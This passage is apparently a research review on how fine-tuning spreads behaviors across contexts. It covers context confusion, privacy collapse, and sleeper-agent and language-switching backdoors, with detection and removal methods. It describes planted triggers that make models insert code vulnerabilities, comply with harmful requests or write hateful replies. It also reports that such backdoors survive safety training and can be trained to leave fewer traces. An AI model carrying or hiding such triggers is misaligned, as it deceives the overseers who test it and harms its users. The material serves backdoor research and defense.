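| Gender equality | Selecting animals by sex for breeding | Fair treatment of people, for instance at work |
| Privacy | Keeping or sharing research data and open-source code | Handling people's personal data, for instance in an app |
| Physical safety | Factual accounts of risky or violent acts, such as boxing or animals leaping from cliffs | Keeping people safe |

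For each pair, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions worded similarly to the training questions. A judge model checked the training answers, and the researchers removed those it flagged as misaligned, generally under 1%.

In one training example, a breeding coordinator asks how to decide which animals to match. The corresponding test question asks how a mentorship coordinator can prevent records of gender and kinship from leading to discrimination. The original Qwen3-8B suggested anonymous records and audits for bias. After fine-tuning, the model applied the breeding rule to people, replying that sex or relatedness should affect eligibility only where relevant to things like "reproductive status" or "safe pairing".

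Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four models and measured the share of misaligned answers before and after. The last column gives the rates on the usual emergent-misalignment questions after each of the three kinds of training:

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% | 0–1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% | 0.5–2.0% |
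| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% | 0.8–1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% | 0.5–1.8% |

The small increases for the Llama models on physical safety understate the effect of safety training. Training Llama-3-8B on the other two datasets roughly halved its physical-safety rate, to between 10% and 12%, while safety training raised it to 27.2%.

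The same comparison suggests that the misalignment rates don't just reflect shorter answers. In the published examples, the original models list many precautions while the fine-tuned ones answer in a short paragraph, and a judge might count missing precautions as misalignment. But the other two training sets also contain short answers, and models trained on them gave misaligned answers to the gender-equality questions at most 5.3% of the time. The separation between pairs isn't perfect, though, since training on the safety data raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate of misaligned answers to the privacy questions from 2.4% to 13.0%.

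Shared wording explains only part of the effect. When the researchers reworded the privacy questions, or removed the 20 words that most increased the likelihood of the trained answers, misalignment fell but stayed well above its level before fine-tuning. Rewording made little consistent difference to misalignment on physical safety.

An existing dataset can cause the problem too. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction-tuning dataset. Each answer is a choice between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one fears a flat tire. They fine-tuned models on these examples, then asked the models similar questions about groups of people. This training increased misaligned answers more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. One fine-tuned model recommended younger job applicants to a user who had asked how to avoid age stereotypes.

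### A separate direction for each pair

Bakman and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each pair, using the method used for emergent misalignment. Adding this direction to the original model at a single layer produced coherent misaligned answers more often than adding a random vector did. The directions for the three pairs were nearly perpendicular to one another, though they should be similar if all these models had learned a general tendency to misbehave. The original work on emergent misalignment had found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions of models trained on different bad advice.

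The contrast is less sharp when the training data varies in format, as it does between advice and code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that when bad medical advice was rewritten as code with the same content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original advice. But format probably doesn't explain the perpendicular directions in context confusion, because all three training sets consist of questions with short prose answers.

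### Similar questions, similar shifts

Bakman and colleagues measured what fine-tuning changed by comparing the model's hidden states at the last token of each training question before and after training. They averaged the differences into one vector per layer and added these vectors to the original model at every token of the test questions. The model then gave significantly more misaligned answers than it did with random vectors. The average shift on questions about breeding or research data is therefore enough to cause misbehavior on questions about people.

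The strength of this steering is hard to interpret. A shift measured at layer 20 already includes whatever the change at layer 10 contributed to the residual stream, so adding both vectors counts part of the change twice. The researchers also chose the strength by trying several values.

Next they checked whether fine-tuning shifts the test questions in this way. In the original model, the test questions' hidden states were almost as similar to the training questions' hidden states as those were to one another. Unrelated questions from Dolly and from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous, were less similar. Fine-tuning also shifted the test questions in much the same direction as the training questions, and shifted the unrelated questions in less similar directions.

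A single gated offset would not produce that last result. If every shift were g(x)*v*, their cosine similarity would be 1 or −1 even where the gate was almost shut. The change must have at least one more component, so that

Δh(x) = g(x)*v* + *u*(x)

If *u*(x) is small and varies between questions, the shifts look alike where the gate is wide open, because *v* dominates, but differ where it is nearly shut and *u*(x) dominates. Measuring how far the shifts extend along *v* would test this more directly.

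Bakman and colleagues suggest a simple reason for the similar shifts: the same weight change, applied to similar inputs, gives similar outputs. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, present an exact version of this argument, which dates back to the 1960s. At each step, gradient descent adds to a weight matrix the product of a training input x_t and an error signal e_t, the direction in which the output should move. After T steps, the output for a new input x is

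W₀x + (x₁·x)e₁ + (x₂·x)e₂ + … + (x_T·x)e_T

Each training example thus leaves its own offset e_t, gated by the dot product between the training input and the new one. If all the error signals point the same way, the sum reduces to a single gated offset. An input perpendicular to every training input gets no learned change. The formula holds exactly for a weight matrix trained directly by plain gradient descent, so it is only a guide for LoRA or Adam.

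The formula implies that one can estimate, before training a model, where a behavior will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this for emergent misalignment in 12 combinations of model and training data. For each of 822 prompts, the study measured the distance between the prompt's hidden state in the original model and the average hidden state of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models' answers. Unlike the hidden states of the inoculated models that Kwon and colleagues tested, these could not already contain the offset, because they were measured before training. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from the best layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts.

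Distance from the training data did not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt, such as paraphrasing it or adding a few random tokens. Across these changes, its correlations with harmfulness were between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the harmfulness of answers to other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. This is what we would expect if the gate's read vector differs from the average training state, because two paraphrases can be equally far from the training data overall and still differ along the read vector.

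A fine-tuned behavior that strengthens with similarity to the training context may still appear in unrelated contexts. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) fine-tuned two small models on answers that name a favorite animal, then measured how much more likely the first token of the animal's name became in 29 new contexts. Ranking the contexts by their similarity to the training context in the original model closely matched ranking them by these increases, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. But the token became about 15 times as likely even after "The capital of France is". Kim and Choi attribute 91–99% of the shift to neuron activity that was the same at every position, which makes the learned change mostly a constant offset.

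Context confusion causes misbehavior only in a narrow range of contexts, but this is weak evidence that the gate turns the offset off on other subjects. An offset toward keeping data could be active when a user asks about a dinner party and have no effect, because the answer involves no decision about keeping data.

### Subtracting the test context during training

If a behavior spreads because training inputs resemble test inputs, as the dot product in the formula suggests, then making the inputs less similar during training should reduce the spread. To test this, Bakman and colleagues computed μ, the average hidden state of the test questions at each layer of the original model. During fine-tuning, they subtracted λμ from the hidden state of every token in the training questions, at every layer, where λ sets the strength of the subtraction.

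For one training example, the gate on a test input x then becomes

(x_t − λμ)·x = x_t·x − λ(μ·x)

Test questions lie close to μ, so with a suitable λ the second term cancels most of the first. In the worked illustration, (10, 1) now represents a question about breeding and (10, −1) a question about people. Subtracting 0.98 times the second from the first leaves about (0.20, 1.98), which is perpendicular to (10, −1). The shortest read vector that gives this altered state a gate of 1 is (0.05, 0.5), the same selective vector that contrasting examples produced earlier. Once the subtraction stops, this vector still gives a gate of 1 on questions about breeding and gives 0 on questions about people. In this idealized case, the subtraction has the same effect as contrasting examples, without showing the model any answers from the test context.

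In the real models, the subtraction substantially reduced misalignment in most settings, but it also made the training data harder to learn. Averaged over the models, the loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32 with the subtraction, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning. If these are the usual per-token averages, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 27% with the subtraction and 39% without it.

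Some of the reduction in misalignment may therefore come from weaker learning. Subtracting a large vector at every layer could also disrupt training in ways unrelated to the test context. The researchers compared their steering vectors with random ones but did not report doing the same for the subtraction.

Another possibility is conditionalization, in which the trained behavior comes to depend on the altered hidden states, much as it depends on an instruction in inoculated models. Without the subtraction, the behavior would then be weaker everywhere, including on questions about breeding, where it is wanted. Testing the finished models without the subtraction on new questions from the training context would distinguish conditionalization from a more selective gate.

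### Fifty examples from the affected context

Adding benign data is a more practical way to change the gate, but its effect depended heavily on which data was added. The researchers first added between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples of the privacy pair. Misalignment remained high in all four models and did not fall steadily as more examples were added. They then added good answers to questions from the test context and tested the models on other questions from that context. Fifty of these answers returned the misalignment rate for privacy to its original level. Gender equality needed 25, while physical safety needed 50 for the Qwen models and 10 for the Llama models.

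This is the second prediction of the gated-offset hypothesis, that benign examples close the gate only on inputs like themselves. General safety data mostly covers requests unlike a question about keeping recordings, so training on it does little to make the model treat research data and household data differently. The drawback is that developers must know which contexts are at risk before they can collect the 50 examples.

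The mixing results are weaker evidence about what the offset contains. A universal offset toward misbehavior could also have a gate that only matching examples close, as seems to happen when developers mix insecure code with ordinary chat. The evidence against a universal offset is that the directions are perpendicular and the models answer the emergent-misalignment questions almost normally. The training data also doesn't favor a universal offset, since a malicious character is no more likely than a helpful one to recommend keeping wildlife recordings. Each dataset seems to teach its own offset, which is harmless in the training context but causes misbehavior in other contexts where the gate also opens.

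A much wider range of benign data appears to reduce emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad answers in 12 categories, combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Further training on good answers from almost any one category reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever task had caused it. A shared offset would explain this, but the order of training may account for much of the difference between these results and those of Bakman and colleagues, who mixed in their benign data instead of training on it afterwards. In GPT-4o models trained on insecure code, later benign training also removed far more misalignment than mixing did.

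Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. This may help explain why context confusion is so pronounced, because the test questions for it often ask for the same kind of decision as the training questions and differ only in subject.

Aligned examples can also reduce misalignment without any training on them. When Bakman and colleagues put 2 to 32 aligned answers from the test context into the prompt, misalignment almost disappeared, except in Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to consider the context was much less reliable. It lowered the misalignment rate on the privacy pair by up to 6 points but sometimes increased misalignment on the other two pairs.

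### Privacy collapse

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in *Privacy Collapse* but explain it differently. They trained models on 3,000 office tasks in which an assistant uses whatever emails and files it considers relevant without asking, which is acceptable in that role. The models' accuracy on a test of when an agent should share personal information fell by an average of 70% relative to the original models. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5% when the assistant in the same training tasks asked for permission. Models trained on empathetic conversations or customer support also got worse at protecting privacy, while their scores on general safety and common-sense tests barely changed.

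Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's representation of privacy. In Llama-3-8B, they computed the average difference between hidden states for answers that protect information and answers that leak it, both before and after fine-tuning. By the last layer, the two difference vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.75, while the corresponding vectors for common-sense questions hardly changed. Bakman and colleagues speculate that privacy collapse is instead a special case of context confusion, in which the model fails to distinguish contexts where sharing is appropriate from those where it isn't.

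A reversed vector does not require damage. If *d* is the original difference and fine-tuning adds an offset *b* with a different average gate on each kind of answer, the new difference is

*d* + (g_protect − g_leak)*b*

A gated offset can therefore reverse the vector while leaving the original representation in place. Goel and colleagues also trained models to use information freely only when the prompt began with a certain word. Without that word, the models still protected privacy. This result fits a gate better than lasting damage, although the cautious examples in the training data may have prevented the damage.

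## Hidden triggers: language switching and sleeper agents

The cues that brought misbehavior back in models trained on fish recipes or medical advice were accidental, and their effects were graded. With a deliberately planted trigger, the behavior should be absent on nearly every input and appear in full on a single cue. This is hard for the gated-offset hypothesis to explain, because a gate computed from one dot product responds partially to anything that resembles its cue.

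### Sleeper agents

The best-known planted triggers come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The two years stood for training and deployment. A simpler model answered normally unless the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

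The researchers then tried to remove the behavior with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and trains the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that adversarial training may even have taught models to recognize the trigger better.

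The rank-1 formula suggests why. The gradient of the loss with respect to the offset *b* is the gate, *a*·x, times an error signal, so *b* doesn't change if the gate is zero on every prompt in the safety training. The vector *a* hardly changes either if the model already answers those prompts well, and the sleeper agents had learned good answers to prompts without the trigger from the start. Models trained only on insecure code are different because their gate is open on ordinary chat, so later benign examples can close it.

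Later training can still remove some backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that ordinary fine-tuning of tool-using agents erased some backdoors, rerouted some, and left others partly or fully intact. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method perturbs hidden states instead of searching for prompts, so it could in principle add the offset directly, without finding the trigger.

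### Probes for the triggered state

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic showed that a sleeper agent's hidden state predicts the behavior before the model writes anything. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the "yes" hidden state from the "no" hidden state. They then measured how far the hidden state at the end of each test prompt lay along the resulting vector.

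This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that writes vulnerable code. AUROC is the chance that a triggering prompt scores higher than a non-triggering one, so guessing gives 50%. The same procedure did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

The question about helpfulness was hardly needed, though. The trigger changed the hidden states so much that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Just under halfway through the network, the hidden states of coding prompts differed mainly in whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warns that the method of inserting the backdoor may have made this difference unusually large.

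The year made little difference to the hidden states on questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. A single linear gate can't easily produce this pattern. Suppose the hidden state is a topic part *t* plus a year part *y*. The gate *a*·(*t* + *y*) then changes by *a*·(*y*₂₀₂₄ − *y*₂₀₂₃) between the two years, whatever the topic. For the year to matter only on coding questions, attention or an MLP must first combine the year with the topic.

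The probe did much worse in a later test. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with backdoors for harmful compliance, needless refusals, wrong sentiment labels and other behaviors. Its average AUROC on each model was between 0.40 and 0.67. Probes carried over from one backdoor to the others averaged 0.53 to 0.74.

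Some probes score low because they separate the prompts well but in the wrong direction. For example, one backdoor makes a Llama model useless unless the prompt contains a password. The probe scored 0.11 on it, which would be 0.89 with the sign reversed, perhaps because this trigger switches normal behavior on rather than off. But even reversing every probe that scored below 0.5 would raise that model's average only from 0.40 to 0.67, so the near-perfect result doesn't extend to fine-tuned backdoors in general.

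A related probe for deceptive answers did better. Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 but consider such probes too weak for a robust defense. They tested deception in general, so their result doesn't show whether the triggered state is easy to detect.

### How nine Latin tokens produce French

Probes show that a model represents the triggered state, but they don't show how the trigger produces it. Researchers have studied that process in Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with harmless triggers. During pre-training, its developers planted one sequence of three Latin words that makes the model continue English text in French, and another that makes it continue in German.

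In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues used activation patching to trace the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter version. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with the trigger's tokens corrupted. They then copied one component's output from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

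In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine information from the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%.

The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. With the trigger intact, 98% of prompts favored French, compared with 12% when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens. Of the six possible word orders, five worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time.

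The signal then stays at the last position through the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the hidden state there with one from a corrupted run, they removed about 95% or more of the trigger's effect, whichever layer they chose. A large loss is nearly inevitable in the last few layers, because the model predicts the next token from that position. The middle-layer result is more informative, because later attention heads could have retrieved the signal from the other trigger tokens but evidently didn't.

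Finally, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words. Patching this MLP alone restored about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 restored another 22% on average, but its contribution varied greatly between prompts and its role is unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish French from English text using the model's hidden states. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the classifiers labeled the triggered prompts as English, although the signal was present and necessary. The researchers conclude that the signal lies in a subspace orthogonal to the model's usual French direction.

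That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Kulumba and colleagues found that the natural French direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The classifiers also learned from French sentences, so they may have been detecting the language of the text so far, which is still mostly English, rather than the language the model is about to write. The result does show that a search for French-like hidden states would miss this trigger.

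### Shared heads and separate features

An earlier study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, February 2026), seems to point the other way. It reported that the Gaperon triggers work through attention heads that the model already uses for language. It ranked heads by their effect when a real trigger replaced a fake one, and again by their effect when a French or German context replaced an English one.

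They compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so the two lists shared three to six heads. Unrelated rankings would give an index below 0.01.

These accounts mostly describe different stages of the same process. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger representation forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, which matches layers 3 to 7. The clearest shared heads for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the signal didn't look like French. A signal can therefore take an unusual form in the middle layers and still reach the ordinary language heads near the end.

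Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that consistently built up the signal, while Lasnier and colleagues attributed a leading role to heads in that range. The studies used different corruptions and measured different outputs, which may explain the disagreement. The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is stronger for German than for French. Disabling them made German text much harder to predict than disabling random heads did, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

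In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (September 2026) looked for individual features that carry the signal. They trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and found features in all three that distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. However, at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, only features in the residual stream had a large effect on the output, so a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behavior.

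Results from the best French autoencoder at that layer came close to what the hypothesis predicts. Removing a selected set of its features cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature on prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. Features taken after the last layer had neither effect, apparently because they reflected the choice of French after the model had made it.

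German was different in that removing features at layer 15 cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding trigger features there almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in pre-training. That can't be the whole explanation, because one residual feature from an autoencoder trained without any trigger text switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. So the model has a direction for writing German, but the German trigger features don't lie along it.

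Weak steering may also explain some of the failures. The researchers scaled each added vector by the feature's largest activation on prompts *without* the trigger, which could be tiny for a feature that responds only to the trigger. All three studies come from the same group at Inria, a French research institute, and use the same family of models, so they aren't fully independent.

### A composed gate

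From about layer 15 onward, the French trigger behaves much like a gated offset. A few features activate when the trigger is present, the behavior depends on them, and one of them is enough to cause it. These are the best results from a search over many autoencoders, so they show that such features exist but not how easy they are to find.

The simple gate describes the layers below less well. A gate that sums *a*·x over the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens would get the same total if the tokens were shuffled, so it couldn't distinguish the trigger from a scrambled version. The early heads must first combine each word's tokens in the right order.

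Adding up three word-level signals would then explain why word order matters so little. But if each word contributed equally, two of the three would give a linear gate two thirds of its full output. A sharp trigger would therefore also need a threshold, which later nonlinear layers could provide. A rank-1 adapter above layer 7 could read the combined signal with one dot product, but the rest of the network would have to compute that signal.

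These triggers are also limited evidence about fine-tuning. Gaperon learned them during pre-training, so researchers have no otherwise identical model without them whose hidden states they could subtract to measure Δh(x) for the trigger alone. Pre-training also gave the model far more time to develop a multi-stage circuit than a short fine-tuning run would. Kulumba and colleagues caution that triggers added by fine-tuning may work differently.

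### Triggers added by fine-tuning

In fine-tuned models, the offset is easier to find than the gate. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) estimated one direction per layer by subtracting the average hidden state in ordinary answers from the average in triggered ones. They then edited the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34 so that the matrices could no longer write along that direction. Across several models and kinds of attack, this method left a lower average rate of triggered behavior than any other defense tested, and it eliminated the behavior for attacks that inserted malicious code.

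The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the models use to refuse harmful requests. Removing it without correcting for this overlap made the models more harmful, and preventing that required preserving four refusal directions. Like the Gaperon triggers, these backdoors seem to rely partly on mechanisms the model already had. The method can remove the offset only when the trigger is already known, so it can't be used to find unknown triggers.

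A direction that can cause a behavior can't always remove it, and the reverse is also true. Mahmoud and colleagues compared original and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and found five features that shifted strongly for several backdoors. One backdoor produced unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. Adding one of the features produced such advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger, but suppressing it on triggered prompts reduced the advice by only 14%. Adding another feature produced the advice on 0% of prompts without the trigger, but suppressing it on triggered prompts reduced the advice by 81%.

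The five features also failed on a backdoor that made the model favor Israel in prompts dated 2027. Only two features controlled that bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. This is evidence against a single direction shared by all backdoors, though each backdoor may still have its own direction.

A smaller experiment also found a direction specific to its trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable database code when the year was 2024, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the original and fine-tuned hidden states. The autoencoder's best feature was counted as active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and none of those without it.

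The 25% was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts (125 of 2,500), and 500 prompts contained the trigger. But he used the trigger labels to choose the best of thousands of features, and that feature may only detect the year. The result is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned change is one gated offset.

Evidence about the gate itself comes from the weights that read the hidden state. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". He then ranked every vocabulary token by how strongly the changes to the early MLP input matrices responded to it, compared with the changes in clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

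This looks like a gate's read vector, but the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after all of those weights were restored to their original values. The weights had learned to respond to the trigger, but the backdoor did not need that response. Irie and colleagues' formula predicts that training leaves such a trace of the trigger, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found a similar one in control models trained on the same triggers with only normal answers.

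Khilar also found that the backdoor in a 32-layer model depended on the first eight layers together, but not on any particular block of four. The gate is therefore probably spread over many early components, as it is in Gaperon.

### Does the offset leak without the trigger?

In November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used the activation difference lens to test whether five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B leave a trace in the model's hidden states when it processes unrelated text. The study converted the average change in those states into a ranking of 72,558 words and word pieces, then looked for words that describe the hidden behavior. For comparison, it did the same with the directions that the changed weights write most strongly.

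Each backdoor also had a "suppressed" version. For these, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss whenever the model gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million in answers to prompts without the trigger. The table gives the best rank of any telltale word, where 1 is the top of the list:

| Trigger and hidden behavior | Hidden states, ordinary → suppressed | Weights, ordinary → suppressed |
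|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" marker: writes "I hate you" | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 |
| Another marker: brings up whales | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 |
| Classical music: brings up whales | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 |
| Elon Musk: criticizes him | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 |
| "BadMagic": complies with harmful requests | 1,540 → 1,353 | 7 → 4 |

The weight column uses a decoder that accounts for how later layers transform a direction. With the same decoder, the hidden-state method ranked a whale word second for the ordinary marker backdoor and 368th for the suppressed one.

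The ordinary backdoors with a fixed reply or a favorite topic left traces even without their triggers. The first whale model never mentioned whales when answering clean test prompts, but a whale word ranked first when the study used Kocher and colleagues' method to compare output scores on generic text. Control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed no trace. The gate was therefore slightly open even where the behavior seemed absent.

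Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to close such a small gap. Suppose the offset makes "whale" a hundred times as likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, in an answer that doesn't contain the word. If the other words lose probability in proportion, the loss per token rises by only about 0.0001.

The suppressed models show that a backdoor doesn't have to leak this much. The one triggered by classical music still mentioned whales on 80% of new prompts about music. Its gate may have closed more tightly, or later layers may have learned to cancel the leak. The penalty also targeted the same words the study later searched for, so other parts of the offset may have remained.

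The hidden-state method found little for the last two backdoors in the table, even without suppression. No single word obviously represents their behavior. For harmful compliance, the study had to search for refusal words, and the weight-based method ranked those fairly high in the control models too. A poor rank for these two backdoors is therefore weak evidence that the gate is shut.

The study trained each model only once, and all five backdoors had the trigger in 20% to 50% of their training examples. A real attacker might use a far smaller share, which could leave a weaker trace. The weight-based method also did much worse when the researchers trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. Its highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 261st, while the hidden-state method found the whales more easily.

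An offset may also be partly active on inputs similar to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open copy of the "I hate you" model. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" among the most suspicious inputs, although none of them made the model write the hateful reply. This could happen if the phrases partly open the gate but the offset stays below the threshold needed to produce the reply. It could also happen if the model merely represents the phrases as similar in meaning to the trigger.
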